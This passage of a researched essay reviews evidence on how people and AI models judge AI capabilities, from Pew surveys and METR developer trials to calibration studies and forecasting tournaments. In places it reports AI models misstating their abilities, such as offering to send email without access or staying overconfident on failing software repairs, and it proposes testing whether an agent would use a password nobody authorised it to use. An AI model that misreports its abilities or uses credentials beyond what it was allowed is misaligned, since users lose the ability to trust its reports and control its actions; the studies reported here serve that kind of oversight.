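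Many people who avoid chatbots don't seem to think they are missing anything. Pew Research Center's *Why Don’t Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026) found that 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, compared with 29% who said they didn't know how to use them. Some may be uninterested because their idea of what the products do is outdated, which would support Simo's view. But Marketplace's *Is AI solving the right problems for consumers?* (2026) describes the gap as one between what AI tools can do and what most consumers find useful. If that is right, companies have at least as much to fix as consumers do.

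Simo and Evans could each cite the growth of agents since then as support for their view. Simo could say that people started delegating work once the products made it easier. Evans could say that he expected the important uses to come from new products built on top of the models, and thought a chatbot might never be the right product. Both would probably agree that demand and capability are separate questions. A retired teacher may have no use for an agent that finds security holes, but the safety of her bank account depends partly on how good such agents are.

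People who find AI unreliable for their own work may be right about that work. Suppose a translator checks 40 chatbot translations of contracts and finds serious mistakes in eight. For her purposes, this is probably better evidence than any benchmark, because it comes from the documents, languages and standards that matter to her. But she would be wrong to conclude from this that AI can't repair software, or that next year's model will make as many mistakes. A programmer who tells her that her experience is out of date also needs evidence, and could get it by trying the newest model on her contracts.

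### Whether heavy users expect too much

Heavy users can also get a false impression of AI's abilities. In the talk that Dubach quotes, Karpathy said that he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected the model, and that he "just trusted the system more and more". The model may have stopped making mistakes, but people who trust a system also tend to check it less, so they find fewer mistakes even if it makes just as many. If an agent gets one task in ten wrong, someone who checks all 50 tasks will find about five errors, while someone who checks only five tasks has a 59% chance of finding none ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$).

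Enthusiasts' reports can also be hard to verify. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI writing company, claimed in a viral essay that AI could build and test an entire app from a short description. Eadicicco reports that some experts doubted this, partly because Shumer hadn't said exactly which model he used or what sort of app it was. He later told her that he mainly used GPT-5.3 Codex and that the app was of "medium to high complexity". The large agent projects of late 2026 make the claim look less surprising, but readers in February had little evidence beyond his word, and he had already apologised once over claims about his own company's model.

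The best evidence that everyday use leads people to overrate AI is a METR trial with early-2025 tools, in which experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A survey of 2,000 adults is harder to interpret, though it is sometimes cited as further evidence. Digi24's *Utilizatorii serviciilor de inteligență artificială consideră că pe ei îi face mai* reports that 86% said AI regularly let them complete tasks they couldn't have done otherwise, yet nearly four in five thought they could keep up their performance if it disappeared tomorrow. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, suggests that chatbots give people a feeling of mental fluency, so that they think their own minds are working well. This would make users overrate themselves, and could even make them underrate AI if they take credit for what it did.

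### What AI models say about themselves

Users can also ask a chatbot what it can do, but its answer may be wrong. A language model learns mainly from text written before a cut-off date months ahead of its release, so the text contains little or nothing about that model. It contains much more about earlier chatbots, including conversations in which they told users that they couldn't browse the web, open files or run programs. A new model that continues this pattern may deny having abilities that the software around it provides.

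Developers can counteract this by training the model on descriptions of itself, or by listing its tools in the instructions that the harness sends. The right answer also depends on the product. If the shop owner with the faulty checkout asks whether the model can run the program, the answer should be no in a simple chat window but yes in a coding agent. A model can also claim abilities it lacks, as when a chatbot with no access to email offers to send a message. In either case, the model's answer isn't based on having tried the task, even if it sounds fluent.

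Anthropic addresses the influence of older ideas in its January 2026 constitution, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. The company wants Claude to recognise that it is a new kind of entity that can differ from stereotypes and stories about AI and from earlier models, including previous versions of Claude. The passage is more about Claude's nature than its practical skills. It also states an aim, so it is not evidence that Claude describes its abilities correctly.

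### How well models predict their own success

Researchers can check a model's claims more easily when the claims are about particular questions or tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied 20 early models and found that they had some ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge, though people were considerably better at it. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to list everything they knew about a topic and checked whether they recalled too much, too little or the right amount. Large enough models showed some grasp of how much they knew.

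Being able to complete a piece of work is different from knowing a fact. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident, with an average prediction higher than its actual success rate.

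Most models were nevertheless better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Barkan and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen task it solves than to a randomly chosen task it fails. Guessing gives 0.5. A model can do well on this measure and still be badly calibrated. If it predicts a 90% chance of success for every task it solves and 80% for every task it fails, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but if it solves only half the tasks, its average prediction of 85% is 35 points too high. A user could rely on such a model's predictions to choose the safer of two tasks to hand over, but not to judge how likely it is to solve either one.

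Overconfidence matters more when failure has a penalty. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. On average, a model that accepted every contract would break even, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would make 50 cents per contract offered.

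After each contract it accepted, the model was told whether it had succeeded. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. Being more selective let it use its limited ability to tell which tasks it could solve, although that ability had not improved. All the models made fairly sensible decisions given the probabilities they stated, but the problem was that those probabilities were too high.

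The third experiment was closest to the way people use agents. Ten models worked on 499 software repairs, each with up to 70 tool calls, and estimated their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average, because their confidence also rose on repairs that were going to fail. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the task. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and it was the weakest model at the repairs. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others. For someone supervising an agent, its growing confidence during a long job is therefore weak evidence that the job is going well.

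A model could wrongly deny that it can run programs and also be too confident about a program it has just written, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the idea that old training text makes models understate their abilities. It is less clear how the models compare with people, because nobody gave human programmers the same tests. On trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures, a study that Barkan and colleagues cite found that models' predictions were generally about as accurate as people's, or better. The newest systems in the experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later ones may do better. On the short programming tasks, Claude models became less overconfident as they became more capable, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

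## Experiments on how people judge AI from experience

Experiments can show how people who have watched an AI system succeed at one task decide what else it can do, which surveys and usage records can't. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to make this judgement the "human generalisation function". People need such a rule because they can't test a chatbot on every question they might ask. For example, a user who sees a model solve a university physics problem may expect it to manage primary-school arithmetic but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

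### How one answer changes expectations about another

Vafa and colleagues describe these expectations as probabilities. For a model $f$ and a question $x$, the prior belief $b(x \mid f)$ is the probability a person assigns to the model answering $x$ correctly. After the person sees the model's answer to a different question, $x'$, the belief becomes $b(x \mid x', f)$. For example, if someone gives a model a 60% chance of answering a metabolism question correctly, then lowers this to 45% after seeing it get a chemistry question wrong, the change in belief is −15 percentage points.

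To measure such changes, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. For each of 15 pairs of questions, respondents estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered the other, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law and medicine to logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 judgements.

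For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs likely to change someone's mind and showed those more often. The full set of judgements is therefore good evidence of how people generalise, but poor evidence of how often they do.

When people changed their estimates, they did so fairly consistently. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict from the text of two questions whether seeing the answer to one would change a person's belief about the other. It achieved an AUROC of 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5. A program that used only whether the first answer was right reached 0.60. Some respondents explained their reasoning, including one who wrote, "This question is just math, it should know".

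Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. BERT predicted that people would change their belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. In one example, seeing a model answer a basic colour question correctly would hardly change people's view of whether it could answer a hard chemistry question, but seeing it fail probably would. This is a sensible way to judge people, since someone who doesn't know their colours is unlikely to know much chemistry. But AI capability is uneven, so the same reasoning can lead people to badly underestimate a model. This might help explain why videos of a chatbot failing the car-wash question were so persuasive, although Vafa and colleagues didn't test that.

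They also checked, on a small scale, whether people are better at judging other people than AI. Respondents saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Their expectations matched the humans' later answers better than the AI's. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) studied choices instead of factual questions, and its participants also predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's. It cites experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people assume an AI will struggle with whatever humans find difficult.

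### Why a more capable model can do worse

Wrong expectations matter most when people use them to decide what to hand over to an AI. Let $t(x, f(x))$ be 1 if the model answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A benchmark uses the same mix of questions for every model, so the score is $\sum_x p(x)\,t(x, f(x))$, where $p(x)$ is the share of the test that each question makes up. In ordinary use, people choose the questions themselves, and they choose differently depending on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues write $h(x \mid f)$ for the share of delegated questions that each question makes up. The model's performance on the work it actually receives is then

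$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x, f(x)).$$

Their example compares two models, and the numbers used here are invented. Model A can only do arithmetic. Its user realises this, gives it 100 arithmetic questions, and it scores 100%. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve a few hard problems, concludes that it is good at mathematics, and gives it 100 questions of each kind. It gets 200 out of 300 right, or 67%. Model B is more capable, and on a fixed test of all 300 questions it would score 67% to model A's 33%. It scores lower in use only because its user wrongly expected it to be able to do single-variable calculus.

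Whether model B's user is worse off depends on the cost of a mistake. If each correct answer is worth $1 and each wrong one costs 50 cents, model A's user earns $100 and model B's earns $150. If a wrong answer costs $3, model B's user loses $100. In general, if a mistake costs $\alpha$ times as much as a success is worth, it makes sense to delegate a question only when the chance of success is above $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. This threshold is 50% when $\alpha = 1$ and 99% when $\alpha = 99$.

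The researchers then compared eight real models, using BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer from each. They scored how well these beliefs matched the models' actual answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave more weight to misplaced trust as mistakes became more serious. With a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. With a threshold of 99%, it had the worst, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, and that smaller ones may do better where mistakes have serious consequences.

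The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the example suggests. The difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and each score is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's estimates of people's beliefs. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people trust a model on the questions it gets wrong. The figures imply an average belief of a little over 60% for both models. The average is slightly higher for GPT-4, probably because it got more of the first questions right, which raised people's expectations overall.

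The score also doesn't account for how many questions each model gets wrong. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the stronger model would get 300 wrong and the weaker one 650. If people delegate 63% of the questions the stronger model would get wrong and 61% of those the weaker one would, they receive 189 wrong answers from the stronger model and about 397 from the weaker one. The study shows that a better model can be harder to judge, and the calculus example shows that this can cancel out its advantage, but the study doesn't show that people were better off with Alpaca than with GPT-4.

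### Confidence from the way an answer reads

Vafa's respondents judged a model's answer to a question they hadn't yet seen it attempt. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, instead had 301 Americans read answers by three language models and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

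A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can read off how strongly it favours answer C over A, B and D. Chatbots don't normally show these numbers to users. In the study they were a fairly good guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers, who saw only the model's written explanations, managed about 0.6, which is not much better than guessing. Steyvers and colleagues call this the discrimination gap. (These internal probabilities are different from the estimates of success that models give in words, which were too high in Barkan's experiments.)

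The researchers also found a calibration gap, which they measured by grouping answers by readers' confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. For example, if readers give 50 answers about a 90% chance of being correct and 30 are correct, that group is off by 30 points. For GPT-3.5, the average error was about 29 points. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the others.

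Most of the error on multiple-choice questions came from readers' overconfidence in the models. But the researchers had picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, including many on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only 55% and 50% of them right. A reader who expected the models to do as well as they do on ordinary questions would have overestimated them. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap as easily, because even a reader who was too optimistic about every answer could still have rated the correct ones higher.

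Longer explanations made readers more confident in the models' answers but no better at telling which were correct. In a second experiment, the models gave a long explanation, a short explanation, or only the answer and a statement of confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Readers trusted answers with long explanations most and bare answers least. Across the three models, readers' AUROC, a measure of how well they distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers.

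Readers did respond to wording, giving lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, both gaps were smaller. This is encouraging for chatbot design, but it didn't make people better at answering the questions themselves. They accepted the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's original answers.

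Steyvers and colleagues suggest that chatbots may give misleading explanations partly because they are trained on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. If so, this training could make chatbots harder to judge even as it makes them more pleasant to use.

### Carrying expectations from one task to another

In real use, people see many answers from the same system. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence against it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how far people's expectations carry over from one task to another. They had 240 people use what appeared to be one AI system for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. They scripted the answers so that the system's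 accuracy on each task was fixed.

People who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because someone who knows little about a system does learn something about the quality of its travel advice from the quality of its grammar. How much they should learn is harder to determine, and for real AI systems it depends on which two tasks are involved.

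Within each task, people changed their minds in the right direction but only about half as much as they should have. Suppose a user's initial opinion carries the same weight as having seen seven correct answers out of ten, so she expects 70% accuracy. She then sees ten more answers, four of them correct. That makes 11 correct out of 20, so she should now expect 55%. If she moves only half as far, she will expect 62.5%. If people are equally slow to change their minds outside the laboratory, and most people's impressions date from an early chatbot, correcting those impressions could take a lot of contact with newer systems.

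Older studies of algorithm aversion found the opposite, that a few visible mistakes could reduce people's trust by more than the evidence justified. The two findings may apply in different situations, since a shocking failure is easier to remember than a run of mediocre results. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for the use of an AI tool after seeing it make mistakes, and those who had seen more mistakes used it less. The researchers expected mistakes on easy tasks to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones, but task difficulty made a difference mainly among participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, mistakes on easy tasks may mislead newcomers more than people who already know that AI's abilities are uneven.

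### Programmers who thought AI made them faster

The experiments so far gave people short tasks and little reason to care about the results, whereas METR's 2025 trial involved experienced programmers doing their own work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 fixes and improvements they wanted to make, and the researchers used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI was allowed for each one. When it was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

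Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The developers predicted reasonably well which jobs would take longest, but they misjudged the difference AI made. This is hard to learn from experience, because a programmer who has just fixed a fault with AI never finds out how long the same job would have taken without it. Screen recordings showed that with AI the developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, although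 Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

The trial is good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, but weaker evidence that they overestimate what it can do. These developers knew their large, complicated projects extremely well, which made them unusually hard to help. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that an agent working alone could often get the main part of a repair right but leave out tests or documentation. Someone might judge that ability accurately and still be wrong about whether using AI saves time. The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

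Similar mistakes occur outside programming. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used easy and hard versions of 12 types of task, including writing a short thank-you note, and found that people overestimate how much AI helps with the easy versions. Describing an easy task to a chatbot and checking the reply can take as long as doing the task without AI.

### Why the follow-up was hard to interpret

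METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, AI appeared to speed developers up. According to METR (2026), the ten developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI could have slowed developers down by as much as 9%. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, and that the trial underestimates the speedup.

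The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

For example, suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI saves no time on 70 of them and half an hour on each of the other 30, so it saves 15% of the time overall. If the developer leaves out 20 of the 30 tasks on which AI helps, AI saves only 5 of the remaining 80 hours, or about 6%. Other developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

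The first trial had some of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. This could have affected the 19% figure, but it doesn't explain why developers were wrong about the tasks they did submit. METR reported no comparable estimate of what developers believed in the second trial, so it's unclear whether they still overestimated the benefit. Their expectations may even have been about right by then, if the tools had improved enough.

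Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including programmers and researchers, how AI affected their work, but did not measure the work itself. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked about value, the median respondent said AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as making a polished dashboard that their project doesn't really need.

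METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more realistic or just more pessimistic. METR also looked at seven people who claimed, on two or more questions, that AI had multiplied the value of their work at least tenfold. Public output was available for two of them, and METR was confident that both were exaggerating. Seven extreme cases are weak evidence about the typical respondent, and only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied.

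### From chatbots to agents

None of these experiments used anything close to the strongest AI systems of late 2026. The most capable model in Vafa's study was GPT-4, and the developers in METR's first trial used tools from early 2025. People's habits of judgement probably change more slowly than the models do, but the errors those habits lead to may change. As models make fewer mistakes, a reader who trusts every answer will be right more often, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

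A larger gap is that Vafa and Steyvers studied answers to questions, while many of the most important capabilities belong to agents. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that people who think of language models as autocomplete tend to dismiss what the models can do when connected to tools. Vafa's notation has a related limitation, since it treats success as a property of a model and a question, without including the harness.

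METR's developers did use agents, but METR asked them how much time they had saved, not which jobs an agent could finish alone. Biswas and colleagues come closest to testing how expectations transfer between different kinds of work, but their participants only accepted or rejected single scripted answers. Someone moving from a chatbot to an agent might carry over more of their opinion because both products have the same name, or less because an agent seems like a different sort of thing.

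Researchers could test this by showing one group of people a model's chat answers to programming questions, a second group recordings of the same model working as an agent, and a third group nothing. Given the harness and the time limit, everyone would then estimate the agent's chance of completing each of 50 new repairs. If the first group's estimates were no more accurate than the third's, the chat answers would have taught them nothing useful about the agent, and if they were less accurate, the answers would have misled them. The same design could test how well people predict whether an agent can break into a simulated network, or whether it would use a password that nobody had told it to use.

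## Forecasts checked against later results

Some researchers already collect such predictions by asking people what AI will achieve by a certain date, recording the answers and then waiting for the results. A good forecasting question names the test, the deadline and the evidence that will settle it, so it leaves much less room for interpretation than a typical poll question. Researchers also record when each answer was given, so unlike Quinnipiac in March, they don't have to rely on people's memories of what they once expected.

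Forecasters usually answer with a probability or a best guess. A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 30% chance of winning a mathematics contest. She scores $(0.3-1)^2=0.49$ if it wins and $0.3^2=0.09$ if it loses. If she really believes 30%, her expected score is 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she says 0% to sound sceptical. The rule therefore rewards honest answers, which an opinion poll can't do.

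A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance isn't necessarily wrong when it happens. Researchers need many questions to find out whether people expect too little or too much, preferably questions whose answers don't all depend on the same thing.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 people joined the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of debate, with incentives for accurate predictions and for arguments that improved other people's predictions. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

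By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
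| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters expected less than the other group. The four results were far from independent, because the same improvements in language models helped with all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. However closely they were linked, that chance can't be higher than 2.3%, the superforecasters' figure for the least likely result. The forecasts were seriously wrong, but the four misses may reflect a single large surprise.

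Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to forecast AI scores on MATH and other benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated the scores by the most and were still too low in the second year, by which time machine-learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that the experts were further off than the forecasters. Both accounts agree that progress was faster than either group predicted.

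The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected too little of AI, but this doesn't show that they are bad at forecasting, since they were about as accurate as the experts over all 38 questions. Both groups expected far too much of another technology, carbon capture. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air by 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

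Members of the public also answered the questions and did much worse. Their typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. But that score covers every subject, including nuclear weapons and renewable energy, so it is little evidence of whether the public expected too much or too little of AI.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked people around the start of 2025 to predict the end-of-year values of several measures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, helped analyse the answers from the 421 participants. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so some of the starting scores changed partway through.

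| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (tasks from professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
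| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were unrepresentative of both the public and experts. AI Digest found most of them through X and its own newsletter, and 73% reported some professional or academic experience of AI. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The group's median benchmark forecasts were mostly close to the actual results, even though it seemed more likely than most to expect too much of AI.

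The largest error in the benchmark forecasts was on cyber offence. Scores on Cybench rose by 47 percentage points, while the median respondent had expected 27. Epoch AI found two likely reasons in the explanations that a few dozen people gave for their forecasts. Some said the tasks were hard and didn't project the existing trend forward. Others thought companies would avoid publishing a high score because it would suggest that their models were dangerous and attract scrutiny. Since the question asked about the best published score, the second group may have judged AI's hacking skill accurately but been wrong about what companies would publish.

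The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was because two opposite errors nearly cancelled out. People who answered before o3 gave a median about 30% below the eventual result, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. The later respondents had seen o3 raise the record from 2% to about 25% and expected the next jumps to be bigger than they were.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench, and only 58% for revenue. The average over the seven questions in the table was about 77%, close to the 80% expected. But only about a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

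The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for acting autonomously, and both went up. The rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks also went up, which respondents had given only a 30% chance. Many of them didn't expect models to help people without expertise much, and forecasts about virology tests and laboratory novices were wrong on the same point. OpenAI decides these ratings itself, however, so the questions test views about its judgement as well as its models.

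### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey that puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its fourth wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and included LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. For the hardest set, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

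A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this result rests on few problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 in the hard set. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but between them they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that AI as a whole could solve. Five out of 15 is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The experts' forecast was still wrong, but the gap between 14% and 33% probably exaggerates how much they underestimated AI.

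In the survey's eighth wave, which opened on 20 April 2026, panellists predicted the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters, and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few late respondents could have seen this figure.

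The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies doubling about every seven months. That is close to the pace of METR's better-known 50% time horizon from 2019 to 2025, so the experts seem to have expected growth to return to the long-run trend, or at least not to continue at the faster recent pace.

The three groups disagreed far more about the next step. The median superforecaster expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters expected the fastest progress, although they had been the most pessimistic about AI in 2022. In an earlier wave, they also gave the earliest median date for AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. They expected this in 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the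 public.

That milestone has nearly arrived as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in the summer of 2026 that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last answered questions for it in 2024, on different events. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters finished slightly ahead of the ten best AI systems, by a margin that could easily be chance. Many superforecasters had predicted an early AI win on ForecastBench, partly because they thought the test suited machines. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes some of them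 and objects to calling them "bullish". Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is fair, since a person can correctly predict when AI will pass a test and still think that passing it means little.

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, asked about harm from AI, and most of its forecasts can't be scored for years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the chance each group gave to AI causing an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. The public expresses more worry about AI than experts do in polls, but gives a lower probability when asked about a particular disaster.

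One question in that wave shows how whether an event counts can depend on a question's exact wording. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, though most people would call it a restriction.

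### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 25 January as the closing date. Final results won't be available until the end of the year, but some individual forecasters have already checked their own predictions.

Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous record holder. She concluded in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecast was much too low. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but she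 also took into account that the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once.

Her less technical predictions held up better. She had picked five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and five harder ones at about 20%, so she expected roughly five successes. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed them in mid-August and found that AI had clearly managed two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A third, writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal, had happened "in spirit", since AI had proved new results but perhaps couldn't explain them well enough to publish. AI was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, and she wasn't sure about a child's birthday party. Overall, she thought AI was reaching such milestones 30%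 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She used two AI models to help with the scoring, and their scores sometimes differed.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of results. According to Todd, the public and superforecasters underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd, who sat on the LEAP panel, says he underestimated progress too. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

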